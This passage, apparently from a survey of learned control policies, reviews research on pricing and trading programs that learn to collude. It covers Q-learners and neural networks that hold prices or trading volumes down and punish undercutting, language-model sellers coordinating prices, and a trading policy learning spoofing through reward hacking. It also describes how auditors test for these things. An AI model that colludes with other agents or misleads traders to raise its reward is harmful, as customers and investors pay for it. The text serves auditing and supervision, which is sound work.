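A poor policy can have a good safety record if a guard intervenes often enough. In one variant of the pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the guard intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps and the system behaved like a standard textbook controller, so the results show little about what the policy had learned.

Frequent interventions can reduce performance even when the guard works perfectly. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a limit on how much a guard can change performance, but the limit is useful only if the guard intervenes selectively and its substitute actions are not much worse than the policy's own. Every intervention also relies on the guard's sensors and model, so an error in either is more likely to cause a crash if the policy constantly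 proposes unsafe actions.

An operator can detect this by logging each intervention and by testing the policy in simulation with the guard switched off. The published results for the learned speed limits near Nashville include part of this evidence, the share of the policy's choices that took effect without intervention. The log is also useful after deployment. If a frozen policy goes from needing one correction per 1,000 kilometres to one per 100, the roads or the sensors have probably changed, and engineers can investigate before the guard meets a case it cannot handle.

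## What happens when several learners share a market

The guards and tests described so far assume that the policy's environment behaves in a fixed way. But a policy that sets prices competes with other policies that may be learning from it. If one shop's pricing program cuts its price, a rival's program earns less and adjusts its own rule, which changes what the first program will earn from the same cut next week. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, point out that the convergence guarantee for Q-learning assumes an environment whose rules stay fixed, so it no longer holds when rivals experiment or learn. This is one reason why testing a learner alone can miss how a group of learners behaves.

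Economists have studied the problem mostly in simulated markets with two sellers. They worry that programs may learn to charge *supra-competitive* prices, which are higher than competition would produce. Programs that learn to trade securities raise the same concern under different trading rules.

### Selection and exploration

The simplest case is a game that two learners repeat without remembering earlier rounds. Each learner keeps one value $Q_i$ for each action $i$ and moves it towards the reward whenever it updates that action. It then picks actions at random, with higher-valued actions more likely:

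$$x_i = \frac{e^{Q_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{Q_k/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how much the learner explores. When $T$ is near zero, the learner almost always takes the action with the highest value, and when $T$ is very high, it chooses almost evenly among the actions.

If each update is small, the many small jumps blend into a smooth motion that an equation can describe. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, give it in this form, where $x$ and $y$ are the two learners' action probabilities and $A$ is the first learner's table of rewards:

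$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\bigl[(Ay)_i - x\cdot Ay\bigr] + T\,x_i \sum_j x_j \ln\frac{x_j}{x_i}$$

The first part of the learner's equation is the *replicator equation* from population biology. An action that earns more than the learner's average, $x \cdot Ay$, becomes more common, as a successful type spreads through a population. The second part is exploration. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) shows that exploration alone increases the entropy of the choices, spreading them more evenly. The rival's equation has the same form and contains $x$, so neither equation can be solved without the other.

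With two actions, $x$ and $y$ become single numbers, the probabilities that each learner takes the first action. The motion stops where

$$a y + b = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}, \qquad a = \frac{a_{11} + a_{22} - a_{12} - a_{21}}{T}, \quad b = \frac{a_{12} - a_{22}}{T}$$

and the rival's matching condition also holds. Here $a_{ij}$ is the reward for action $i$ when the rival takes action $j$.

A game from Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, shows what this predicts. Two players each have 2 dollars, which they can keep or pay into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor $g$ and the players split it equally. With $g = 1.8$, one player's reward in dollars is:

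| | Rival pays in | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in | 3.60 | 1.80 |
| Keep | 3.80 | 2.00 |

Paying in resembles holding a high price, and keeping resembles undercutting. Keeping earns 0.20 more whatever the rival does, so paying in is a *dominated* action. The game has one *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone, and in it both players keep their money. Here $a = 0$ and $b = -0.2/T$. The equation predicts that the learners compete, apart from some random exploration, with each ending up paying in 2 per cent of the time at $T = 0.05$ and 27 per cent of the time at $T = 0.2$.

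Other games have more than one possible outcome. Suppose two traders each earn 1 if they choose the same one of two exchanges and nothing otherwise. When the temperature $T$ is above 0.5, the only resting point is an even split. At 0.25, each trader chooses the same favoured exchange about 98 per cent of the time, and their starting point determines which one. A small change in exploration can therefore change the outcome abruptly. Kianercy and Galstyan prove that two-action learners of this kind always settle down rather than cycle when $T$ is above zero.

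### Cooperation through shared errors

The equation assumes that the learner updates the value of every action equally often. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the value of the action it has just taken, so its values for rarely used actions can stay out of date for a long time. A newer analysis, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), therefore includes the probability that a learner tries each action.

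Banchio and Mantegazza simulated pairs of learners that take the action with the highest value, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ they pick at random. The learners have no memory of their rival's moves, so they cannot retaliate. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, pairs learned to keep their money when the pool grew slowly, but mostly paid in when it grew fast.

Suppose both players are paying in and $g = 1.8$. Paying in earns about 3.51 a round once the rival's random moves are included. Players rarely try keeping, but it earns about 3.71 when they do, so their estimate of its value rises until it exceeds their estimate for paying in. One player switches, the other soon follows, and keeping now earns only 2.09. Both players keep in nearly every round, so their estimate for keeping falls quickly. They try paying in too rarely to lower its estimate, which still reflects the time when both paid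 in. Both go back to paying in, and the cycle repeats.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*, because the two learners' estimation errors become correlated although they experiment independently. Cooperation can survive only if exploration stays below

$$\varepsilon^* = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

which is 0.67 for $g = 1.8$ and 0.18 for $g = 1.2$. Below this limit the outcome depends on the starting values. In the cooperative case with $g = 1.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their formula implies that both players prefer to pay in about 99 per cent of the time, where the replicator equation left only a small share due to exploration. The formulas assume that both learners start with the same values, and without that assumption the motion can be chaotic. The effect disappears when learners update all actions at the same rate, as the replicator equation assumes.

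### The two-firm pricing experiment

Calvano and colleagues gave their learners a memory. Two firms with a unit cost of 1 set prices at the same moment, and firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. The Nash equilibrium price of a single round is about 1.473, and the price that maximises the firms' joint profit, the monopoly price, is about 1.925. The formula gives the temptation to undercut:

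| Prices | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.66, firm 2 charges 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

Each firm chooses from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Its state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 states and 3,375 values to learn. Exploration fades to zero, and a session ends when both firms' best actions in every state have stayed the same for 100,000 periods. The firms' pricing programs do not communicate, are given no information about demand, and are trained only to earn profit. In 1,000 sessions for each setting, they consistently learned to set prices well above the competitive level.

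Researchers usually report the result as a *collusion index*, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price:

$$\text{CI} = \frac{\bar p - p^N}{p^M - p^N}$$

Calvano and colleagues use the same fraction with profits in place of prices. The two versions can differ a lot, because profit changes little near the monopoly price. If both firms charge 1.775, the price index is 0.67 and the profit index is 0.86.

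High prices alone do not prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier study in which short-sighted learners without memory restricted output even more than far-sighted ones, which suggests that the restriction came from a failure to learn. To economists, collusion requires that a firm would lose money by undercutting its rivals because they would punish it. The distinction also matters in law, since competition authorities typically act against agreements, not high prices as such.

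Calvano and colleagues used a *forced-deviation test*. After training, they made one firm undercut the other for a single period, then let both programs continue. The other firm cut its price in response, and both prices gradually returned to their earlier level. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting and then resume cooperating.

### Auditing the punishment

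In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of learners in the same market and then froze them. The average price index was 0.668. When one firm was forced to undercut, its rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their previous pattern in 98.2 per cent of pairs, after 4.7 periods on average. The undercut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. Having reproduced the original result, they tried to find out what caused it.

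The first test forced one firm to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, which should benefit its rival. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price anyway, to about 1.51, and prices returned as before. The price cut is therefore not a specific response to undercutting, but it could still be part of a punishment scheme that reacts to every departure from the usual price.

The return to high prices was also weak evidence. Two frozen policies turn each of the 225 states into exactly one next state, so a computer can follow every possible path. In 914 pairs, all 225 states led to the same price or the same repeating cycle of prices, so such a pair returns to that price or cycle after any disturbance. Pairs of random policies returned in 70 per cent of trials, though more slowly. A real scheme of brief punishment followed by forgiveness would also lead back from every state, so the return neither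 proves nor disproves punishment.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-matched frozen policies from separate training runs to test whether each program had learned a strategy that worked with new partners. Across 2,000 random pairings, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when both programs had settled on the same price with their old partners, so the new pairs lacked a shared way of returning to that price. The result was similar against a scripted opponent that charged a high price until undercut and the competitive price from then on. Of the trained programs, 77 per cent undercut this opponent within four periods.

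The most direct test of deterrence is to compute a firm's best possible deviation. If the partner's policy is frozen, the firm faces an ordinary decision problem with 225 states, which standard methods solve exactly. The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing their best response. This is compatible with the finding that single undercuts lose money, because in that forced-deviation test the firm undercuts once and then follows its old policy through the price war. The best plan accounts for the partner's reactions at every step and can keep departing from the old policy for as long as that is profitable.

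Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used a fixed training length, so they also trained five pairs until their policies met Calvano and colleagues' stability requirement. The best plan still produced a gain, but the average was smaller, at 10.4 per cent.

The programs miss these gains because exploration fades while they are charging high prices, before most of the table has been updated much. If this explanation is right, adding more prices should weaken coordination, because the same amount of exploration has to cover more states. The index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200, though prices still stayed above the competitive level.

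The audit covers one simulated market with learners that store their values in a table, and its best-response figure assumes that the partner never adapts. Customers pay the higher price whether or not the programs punish undercutting, so the dispute over punishment affects only the remedy. If nothing deters undercutting, an authority that looks for threats between the programs may find none.

### Deep learners that retaliate

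Neural networks may learn something different. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, put soft actor-critic, a policy-gradient method, into the same market with continuous prices. Soft actor-critic needed about 50,000 periods, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning. At one price change an hour, that is about six years instead of more than a century.

After 100 training runs, Frick forced each firm in turn to undercut for one period. The undercut lost money in 36 per cent of these tests, and in those cases the rival typically cut its price before both firms raised their prices back up together. In one run that Frick examined closely, the firms returned to their earlier prices after small deviations but settled near the competitive price after large ones. A policy that can settle at two price levels in this way behaves very differently from most of the audited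 Q-learners.

The 36 per cent figure does not measure how often punishment emerged. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41 per cent of undercuts already lost money. A firm already near the competitive price has little to gain from undercutting, so an unprofitable undercut is evidence of punishment only if prices are high. The average profit index was about 30 per cent, below Frick's 40 per cent benchmark for random prices. When Frick repeated the undercut for five periods, 83 per cent of the unprofitable ones remained unprofitable. These tests still fall short of a full best response, and Frick leaves re-matching for future work.

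*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2026) reports pricing programs that distinguish between price cuts and price rises. Each receives a summary of the last eight periods and chooses among six moves relative to the rival's price, from a large cut to a step upwards. The average price was 1.646, or 38 per cent of the way to the monopoly price. The program lowered its price by 0.057 when the rival cut its price by two steps (about 0.16) for five periods, and raised it by 0.099 when the rival raised its price by two steps.

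This is the asymmetry that the audited Q-learners lacked, but ordinary competitors also respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, argues that a response is strong evidence of attempted collusion only if it costs the punisher money in the short run. Banerjee's programs do not clearly meet this standard. If both firms start at 1.646 and the rival drops to about 1.49, the most profitable immediate reply is about 1.48. Cutting to 1.59 is a smaller reduction than that.

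Banerjee also tested the supposed cause by modifying the market so that buyers commit in advance to purchase from a seller that undercuts by enough. That seller then keeps some customers while its rival retaliates. Programs trained in this market charged 6.2 per cent above the competitive price, compared with 11.75 per cent in the ordinary market. Forced undercuts from the same starting prices also led to smaller later losses than in the ordinary market. This supports the view that a learned expectation of lower profit after retaliation was keeping prices up.

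### Learners that cannot collude

Some learning methods rule out high prices by design. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) consider learners that eventually almost never take an action if another would have earned more in nearly every past round.

Nisan and Zerah prove that such learners end up within two grid steps of the competitive price almost all the time. Their proof works by repeated elimination, which Calvano and colleagues' market can illustrate. The highest price a rival can charge there is 1.97, and the best reply to it is about 1.68. Whatever the rival does, 1.68 earns more than any higher price, so both learners give up the prices above it. With the rival now at 1.68 or less, the best reply is at most 1.56, so they give up the prices above that too. The highest remaining price falls to 1.51, then 1.49, and on towards 1.473, while the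 lowest remaining price rises in the same way.

The result covers several standard algorithms, and it still holds if the learners remember a limited number of past events. Memory alone therefore does not explain the high prices set by Calvano and colleagues' programs. The theorem does not apply to their Q-learners because they value the state that a price leads to as well as the immediate profit, so they can rate a low price as worse even when it always earns more immediately. Nisan and Zerah also prove that learners can sustain high prices together even if they meet a weaker, more familiar requirement, which is to do as well on average as the best single price in hindsight.

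The theorem can be used to check a seller's algorithm before deployment, but it applies only if every seller uses a suitable one, and far-sighted programs may earn more. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives a lower bound on the probability that ordinary Q-learning programs lock in prices above the competitive level, for any number of firms. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that enough exploration removes the effect, and finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

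### Sellers that differ

Most of these experiments pair a program with a near copy of itself, which makes coordination easier. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) put sellers run by large language models in markets with one another and with Q-learners. The language models received written instructions to maximise profit over a long or short horizon.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
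|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Language model and frozen Q-learner | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

Differences in language model size had almost no effect, since the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that testing identical programs against each other may overstate the risk in a mixed market. The rise from two sellers to three suggests that adding a competitor does not always lower prices.

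Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked whether firms would choose policies that collude. Each firm picked a pre-trained Q-learning policy and a learning rate, then competed against an unfamiliar opponent for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. When the firms had equal costs, one equilibrium of these choices gave a profit index of about 70 per cent and another about 50 per cent. When one firm's costs were 20 per cent lower, collusion did not persist, because that firm gained more from undercutting.

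Luo and colleagues' result qualifies the re-matching test. In the audit, programs with learning switched off failed to coordinate with new partners, but programs that keep learning can coordinate with new partners within months. Calvano and colleagues had earlier found a similar recovery when they re-matched programs with learning switched on, though it took tens of thousands of periods. Forcing firms to change their programs or partners might therefore lower prices only temporarily.

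### Freeze, re-match, compute the best response

The dispute over punishment suggests a way to test these policies. The tester first freezes them all, so that the result is repeatable and reflects only what they learned before the test. The tester then measures prices when the policies are grouped with their original training partners, and again when they are grouped with policies from separate training runs. If prices stay high in the new groups, each policy has learned a strategy that it carries from one group to another. If prices collapse, the behaviour depends on the original group, and testing a single policy would not have revealed it.

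Computing the best response then shows whether any firm could gain by departing from the high price. A tester can compute it exactly for a table with 225 states but not for a large neural network. For a network, the tester can instead train a new learner against the frozen partner, as in the earlier search for opponents that exploit a weak spot. If the new learner gains by deviating, the partner does not deter deviation. If it gains nothing, it may have trained badly, so this search needs the same planted-fault check as a search in a driving simulator.

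Finally, the tester should switch learning back on and check whether learners that were not trained together return to high prices, how long this takes, and how the results change when their costs or algorithms differ.

Sales records cannot replace these experiments. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose by almost a third where nearby competitors had also adopted pricing algorithms, and did not change significantly where only one station had. This is evidence of harm to customers in a real market, but past prices do not show how a program would have responded to a price that no firm charged. An authority would need working copies of the competing programs from the period under investigation, like the past versions that Nasdaq stores for the SEC. Re-matching would require such copies from every major seller.

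## Learned trading strategies and market quality

Traders see only a market price that combines everyone's orders with chance, whereas shops can read their rivals' posted prices. Learning programs have two main uses in financial markets. One is *optimal execution*, which means buying or selling a large holding without moving the price too far, as RBC's Aiden does. The other is *informed speculation*. For example, a fund that has worked out that an asset is worth more than its price wants to buy as much as possible before its own buying raises the price to that value.

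In both jobs, traders do better by limiting the size of their orders, because a large order moves the price against the trader who places it. When several traders do the same job at once, their orders also worsen one another's prices. Each would earn more if they all traded less, but each has an incentive to trade more than the rest.

### A market with two informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market to find out whether learning speculators hold back together. It extends a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which one informed trader hides among people who trade for unrelated reasons. A new short-lived asset trades in each period, and four kinds of participant meet:

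- two or more speculators, who know the asset's true value
- a noise trader, whose order is random
- "information-insensitive" investors, such as pension funds or amateurs who follow charts, who buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above
- a market maker, who sees the total of the speculators' and the noise trader's orders and sets the price

The market maker wants a price close to the true value but also wants to avoid a large inventory. If there are many information-insensitive investors, inventory matters more, and the price is roughly

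$$p = \bar v + \frac{y}{\xi}$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average value, $y$ is the total order that the market maker sees, and $\xi$ measures how strongly the information-insensitive investors respond to the price. The main experiments use $\xi = 500$, so an order for 100 units raises the price by 0.2.

Suppose that the average value is 1, that this period's asset is really worth 2, and that there is no noise:

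| Orders | Price | Profit of trader 1 | Profit of trader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 167 (competition) | 1.67 | 56 | 56 |
| Both buy 125 (full cartel) | 1.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Trader 1 buys 187.5, trader 2 buys 125 | 1.63 | 70 | 47 |

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. Each program observes the current true value and the previous period's value and price, then chooses one of 15 order sizes. The programs cannot communicate, and they receive no description of the market or of each other. A run ends only when every program's best actions have stayed the same for a million periods.

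With little noise, the two programs reached a profit index of about 0.75 on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a full cartel. Their profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level.

### What happens to the price

Dou and colleagues measure market quality in three ways. *Price informativeness* is the variance of the speculators' total order divided by the variance of the noise trader's. *Liquidity* is high when an extra random order adds little to the market maker's inventory. *Mispricing* is the gap between the average price and the true value. All three got worse as collusion increased. For two speculators and little noise, the model's formulas give the sizes, with competition set to 100:

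| | Competition | Profit index of 0.75 | Full cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculators' profit | 100 | 109 | 112.5 |
| Price informativeness | 100 | 77 | 56 |
| Liquidity | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Mispricing | 100 | 125 | 150 |

In the middle column, where both programs are assumed to trade in the same fixed proportion to their information, a 9 per cent rise in profit comes with a 25 per cent rise in mispricing. Profits alone therefore understate the damage to the price.

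Each program earned about 54 per period, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. The noise trader and the market maker roughly broke even. Competing speculators would have earned about 49 each, so most of the investors' loss comes from trading against better-informed speculators, and collusion increases that loss by about a tenth.

### Price triggers

The speculators cannot see each other's orders, but when there is little noise, an unusually large move in the last price towards the true value shows that somebody traded heavily. The programs learned to trade modestly after a modest price move and aggressively after a strong one. Economists call this a *price-trigger strategy*.

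Dou and colleagues confirmed with forced-deviation tests that the programs used a price trigger. They made one of two speculator programs trade more for a single period, which raised its profit and lowered the other's. In the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The researchers also disturbed the price with outside orders. An order worth 0.25 per cent of a speculator's usual trade had no effect on the programs. Orders worth 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all set off aggressive trading of about the same size, which had mostly faded a period later. A price trigger should produce this pattern, because the response depends on whether the price crosses a threshold and not on how far it moves beyond it.

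The strongest evidence is a control. When the researchers removed the previous price from what the programs observe, the profit index fell to zero.

Trial and error is enough to produce this behaviour. Early in training, when the opponent's orders are mostly random, large orders earn the most. As exploration fades, both programs trade heavily, which reduces profits and lowers the estimated values of large orders. After a modest price move, those values eventually drop below the values of small orders, and both programs switch to small orders. Small orders cause another modest price move, so the same states recur and the programs update their estimates with the higher profits from trading less. After a strong price move, large orders still have the highest estimated value.

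### Strategies discarded after bad luck

When the standard deviation of the noise trader's order rises from 0.1 to 100, the price carries little information about what the speculators did. The triggers disappear, so a forced deviation brings no response. Each program still earns about 54.

A learning error keeps profits high. If the noise trader buys 100 units, the price rises by 0.2. A speculator buying 167 units then pays about 33 more, and one buying 125 pays 25 more. Random noise trades therefore make the results of large orders vary more than those of small ones.

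Suppose that a large order earns either 70 or −50 with equal probability, an average of 10, that a small order earns 8, and that the learning rate is 0.1. If the program's estimates for both orders start out correct, one loss cuts its estimate for the large order from 10 to 4. The program then switches to the small order and, apart from rare exploration, never tries the large one again, so the underestimate persists. If the large order instead makes a gain, the estimate rises to 16, but the program keeps choosing that order, and later results pull the estimate back towards 10.

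Dou and colleagues call this *over-pruning*, or "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the triggers. It also dominates at any noise level when there are few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then focuses on inferring the true value from the orders, and speculators have to trade so cautiously that the price reveals little about them. With $\xi = 5$, the speculators' profits came from the noise trader instead.

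More noise in the market weakens the triggers and strengthens over-pruning. Raising the weight on future profits strengthens the triggers but barely affects over-pruning. Adding speculators eventually weakens both mechanisms.

A program that learns more slowly can avoid over-pruning because it averages over many more results. In a March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues varied the learning rate in the noisy market. The profit index was 0.8 to 0.9 when both programs used the fastest rate and 0.1 to 0.2 when both used the slowest. When a slow learner traded against a fast one, the slow learner's index reached 1.2 and the fast one's fell to 0.1. Each firm therefore has a reason to slow its own program's learning, although profits collapse if they all do. When the programs chose their own learning rates, they could settle on the fast, biased ones.

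A rule limiting what trading programs remember might prevent triggers, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could worsen over-pruning.

The programs also took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to learn. At one trade per second, 20 million periods would fill more than three years of American trading hours, so firms would have to do most of this training in simulators, against imitations of their rivals. Programs that trained apart might not hold back together when they first met. Pricing programs mostly did not when researchers matched them with new rivals.

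### Two programs selling the same asset

Programs selling the same asset can end up racing each other to sell, which leaves both worse off. Koulouris and Campajola use a simulated game in which two programs must each sell 100 units within ten periods, starting from a price of 10. Each unit that either program sells lowers the price both receive in that period by 0.002 and the price in all later periods by 0.001. If both sell ten units per period, each receives 13.0 less than the 1,000 its holding was worth at the start, which is the smallest combined loss possible. But a program that sells early avoids some of the price falls its rival will cause, so both rush to sell. At the Nash equilibrium, each sells 27 units in the first period and loses 14.9 in total.

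Koulouris and Campajola (2026) found in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* that programs that see only the current situation stay close to the competitive cost. Programs that also see recent prices and their own trades get below that cost much more often and for longer. This agrees with the control experiment in the speculation market, where removing the previous price ended the collusion.

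Koulouris and Campajola (October 2026) looked for the cause in a follow-up, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*. They trained ten pairs of neural networks with proximal policy optimisation and then froze them. Neither network in a pair had access to the other's trades or remaining units. In all ten pairs, both networks' costs were lower than at the Nash equilibrium but higher than with even selling.

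The researchers tested for punishment in three steps:

1. They trained a new network against a fixed replay of the average learned schedule. It found a cheaper way to sell in every run.
2. They took the first trade from the average of these cheaper plans and forced one of the original networks to make it. That network then continued as it had learned.
3. They ran the rest of the game twice, once with the other network free to respond and once with it following its usual schedule.

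When free to respond, the other network sold more in periods 2 to 5 and less later, which lowered the price while the deviator still had units to sell. In every pair, whichever network deviated, this cost the deviator more than it had gained. The responding network earned about as much as it would have without responding, but nearby plans would have earned it more and hurt the deviator less, so self-interest alone is a poor explanation of the response. During training, similar opening trades became more common until about episode 18,000 of 40,000 and then rarer, as they would if punishment had made them unprofitable.

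### How far these tests go

Koulouris and Campajola report that the punishment outweighed the gain in all 10,000 of their test cases. That number overstates the evidence, because they set random price movements in the liquidation game almost to zero. The 500 test games for each pair are therefore nearly identical, and the cases amount to ten pairs with two roles each. Ten successes out of ten is still a clear result for that setting, but it may not hold in a noisy market, where Dou and colleagues found that triggers disappear.

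The choice of deviation matters more. The new network trained against a schedule that could not react, so it learned how to exploit a passive rival. The researchers did not search for the best way to exploit a rival that responds. A late deviation is an obvious candidate. A network that sells extra units in period 9 faces no retaliation, because its rival has to sell whatever it has left in period 10. There is less to gain by then, but departing from the usual schedule over the last three or four periods might still be profitable.

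Dou and colleagues also do not search all possible strategies. Their tests suggest that a speculator would not profit from a small change of strategy, but a larger change might still be profitable. In the earlier audit of pricing programs, single undercuts usually lost money too, but the best full plan for deviating made money. Neither trading study reports testing its programs against ones they had not trained with. The evidence therefore supports the claims that learners trained together can earn more than they would under competition and that they respond to deviations in quiet markets, but it does not yet establish that these responses would deter a determined trader.

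### Collusion without an agreement

Some critics reject the word "collusion". In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) points out that to collude means to have a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues themselves say that their programs have no agreement, communication or intent.

The model partly supports this objection. In the example above, the price would reach the true value of 2 only if the speculators bought 500 units between them, but even speculators who compete buy only 333. Informed traders always hold back, because they would earn nothing from their information if they didn't, so holding back is not by itself a sign of wrongdoing.

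Dou and colleagues reply by defining collusion through behaviour. Traders collude if they earn more than competing traders would, and if each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. On this definition, the harm to other traders is the same whether or not anybody intended it. Giovanna Massarotto of Penn Carey Law similarly argues, in an essay summarised in Penn Today's *Defining AI collusion depends on consumer harm and algorithms*, that the real issue is whether algorithms harm consumers or simply set prices more efficiently.

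The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Brown's point matters for liability, because two firms whose programs learned separately would leave no communication or shared intent for competition authorities to find, while the harm matters for how an exchange or supervisor designs the market. The behavioural definition is weakest for over-pruning, where a program trades too cautiously because it gave too much weight to a few bad results. Calling the firm a conspirator would be odd, and a supervisor could hardly order it to trade more.

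Hao Yang's 2025 conference discussion of the paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, is more reassuring. It concludes that past policies based on economic theory remain largely valid because the learners behave much as that theory predicts (Yang, 2025). This is fair for triggers, which economists have studied since the 1980s, but it helps less where the law requires an agreement and the theory does not.

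### Learned manipulation

Traders who hold back leave a price less accurate than it could be, but a trader can also distort a price on purpose. In *spoofing*, a trader posts orders it intends to cancel, so that others see demand that does not exist and adjust their prices. American law defines spoofing partly by the intent to cancel, which raises Brown's question again and makes it harder to answer. A prosecutor can search a human trader's messages for evidence of a plan, but with a neural network can examine only its parameters and a log of its orders.

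Spoofing could not have appeared in either simulation above, because the programs there cannot post an order and then cancel it. A policy can learn only the manipulation that its actions permit and its simulated market rewards. Suppose a program can post and cancel orders, is rewarded only for profit, and trains among simulated traders who react to the orders they see. Misleading orders can then raise its reward, which would be reward hacking. If the simulated traders ignore others' orders, the program gains nothing by misleading them, and a clean test record is weak evidence of what it would learn in a market where traders do react.

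A firm can test a frozen policy by simulating the same trading day twice, the second time hiding the policy's unfilled orders from the other traders. If the policy's profit drops in the second run, those orders were earning money by influencing other traders. The result shows the firm which orders to examine, but it does not prove manipulation, since honest dealers also cancel orders and influence others with their quotes. Kill functions and message limits cannot replace this test, because they restrict how much a program does regardless of why its orders are profitable.

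### What a firm, an exchange and a supervisor can see

| | Can observe | Cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Its own policy, reward, simulator and past versions | Rivals' policies and most of their orders |
| Exchange | Every order and cancellation on its own market, and which member sent it | The policy behind the orders, and trading elsewhere |
| Supervisor | Records from several firms and markets | How a policy would have responded to events that never happened, unless it obtains a working copy |

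*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes research on the London Stock Exchange that used the exchange's message-level data, which include failed orders that public trade records omit. With these data, the researchers could measure races between traders that last microseconds.

Even so, the two mechanisms would be hard to detect. Price triggers would produce bursts of heavy trading after large price moves, but important news also produces them. Over-pruning would only make orders somewhat smaller, with no bursts, messages or punishment. To notice this, an exchange would need to know how large orders would be under competition, which depends on how many traders were informed and what they knew.

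Patterns in human dealers' behaviour have sometimes been easier to see. Dou and colleagues cite 1994 research showing that Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar. The pattern was visible in public quotes, and economists went on to ask whether the dealers were implicitly colluding.

A firm is best placed to find over-pruning in its own program, since it can train a slower learner in the same simulator and compare the two programs' profits. It has much less reason to look for triggers, because they increase its profits.

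### Supervisors and real markets

According to Dou and colleagues' March 2025 draft, the SEC had warned of trading programs that learn to coordinate without any agreement, and it proposed rules on AI in 2023. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets supervisor, reported on the use of AI in trading the same year. The draft also reports that Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair until January 2025, said machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but it cites no data for his claim.

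By July 2025 the researchers had presented their work at the Federal Reserve Board, at FINRA, which oversees American brokers, and at a meeting of heads of financial stability at the Bank for International Settlements. They told Fortune (2025) that such research can help regulators find gaps in existing rules. These presentations did not commit any supervisor to act. The SEC's approval of Nasdaq's learned waiting times is more concrete, because it was a formal decision about a real learning system.

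Evidence from real markets is thin and mostly indirect. In November 2023, Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* reported that there was no evidence of AI collusion in financial markets yet. Dou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which AI-driven strategies profited mainly from amateur investors who follow charts. The same kind of investor loses money in Dou and colleagues' simulation, but would also lose to well-informed traders who competed instead of colluding.

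Research on earlier trading algorithms, most of which followed hand-written rules, has found mixed effects on market quality. Aldridge's survey reports that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made quotes more informative. It also reports that high-frequency traders worsened, but did not start, the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed. These findings do not show what happens when several programs learn from one another.

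A better study would follow the research on German petrol stations and compare markets before and after several traders adopt learning programs. Dou and colleagues have in mind an option or future close to expiry, whose true value soon becomes public, so researchers could measure mispricing directly. They would also need to know which firms had switched to learned policies and when. Firms rarely publish this, but a supervisor could ask them.

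## Policies that adapt to people and change them

People change in response to a social robot, just as rivals change in response to a pricing program. Many robots are meant to change people. A robot tutor should teach a child new words, and an exercise coach should make a patient more active. An analyst therefore has to find out how a learned policy changes people and whether they would accept the change.

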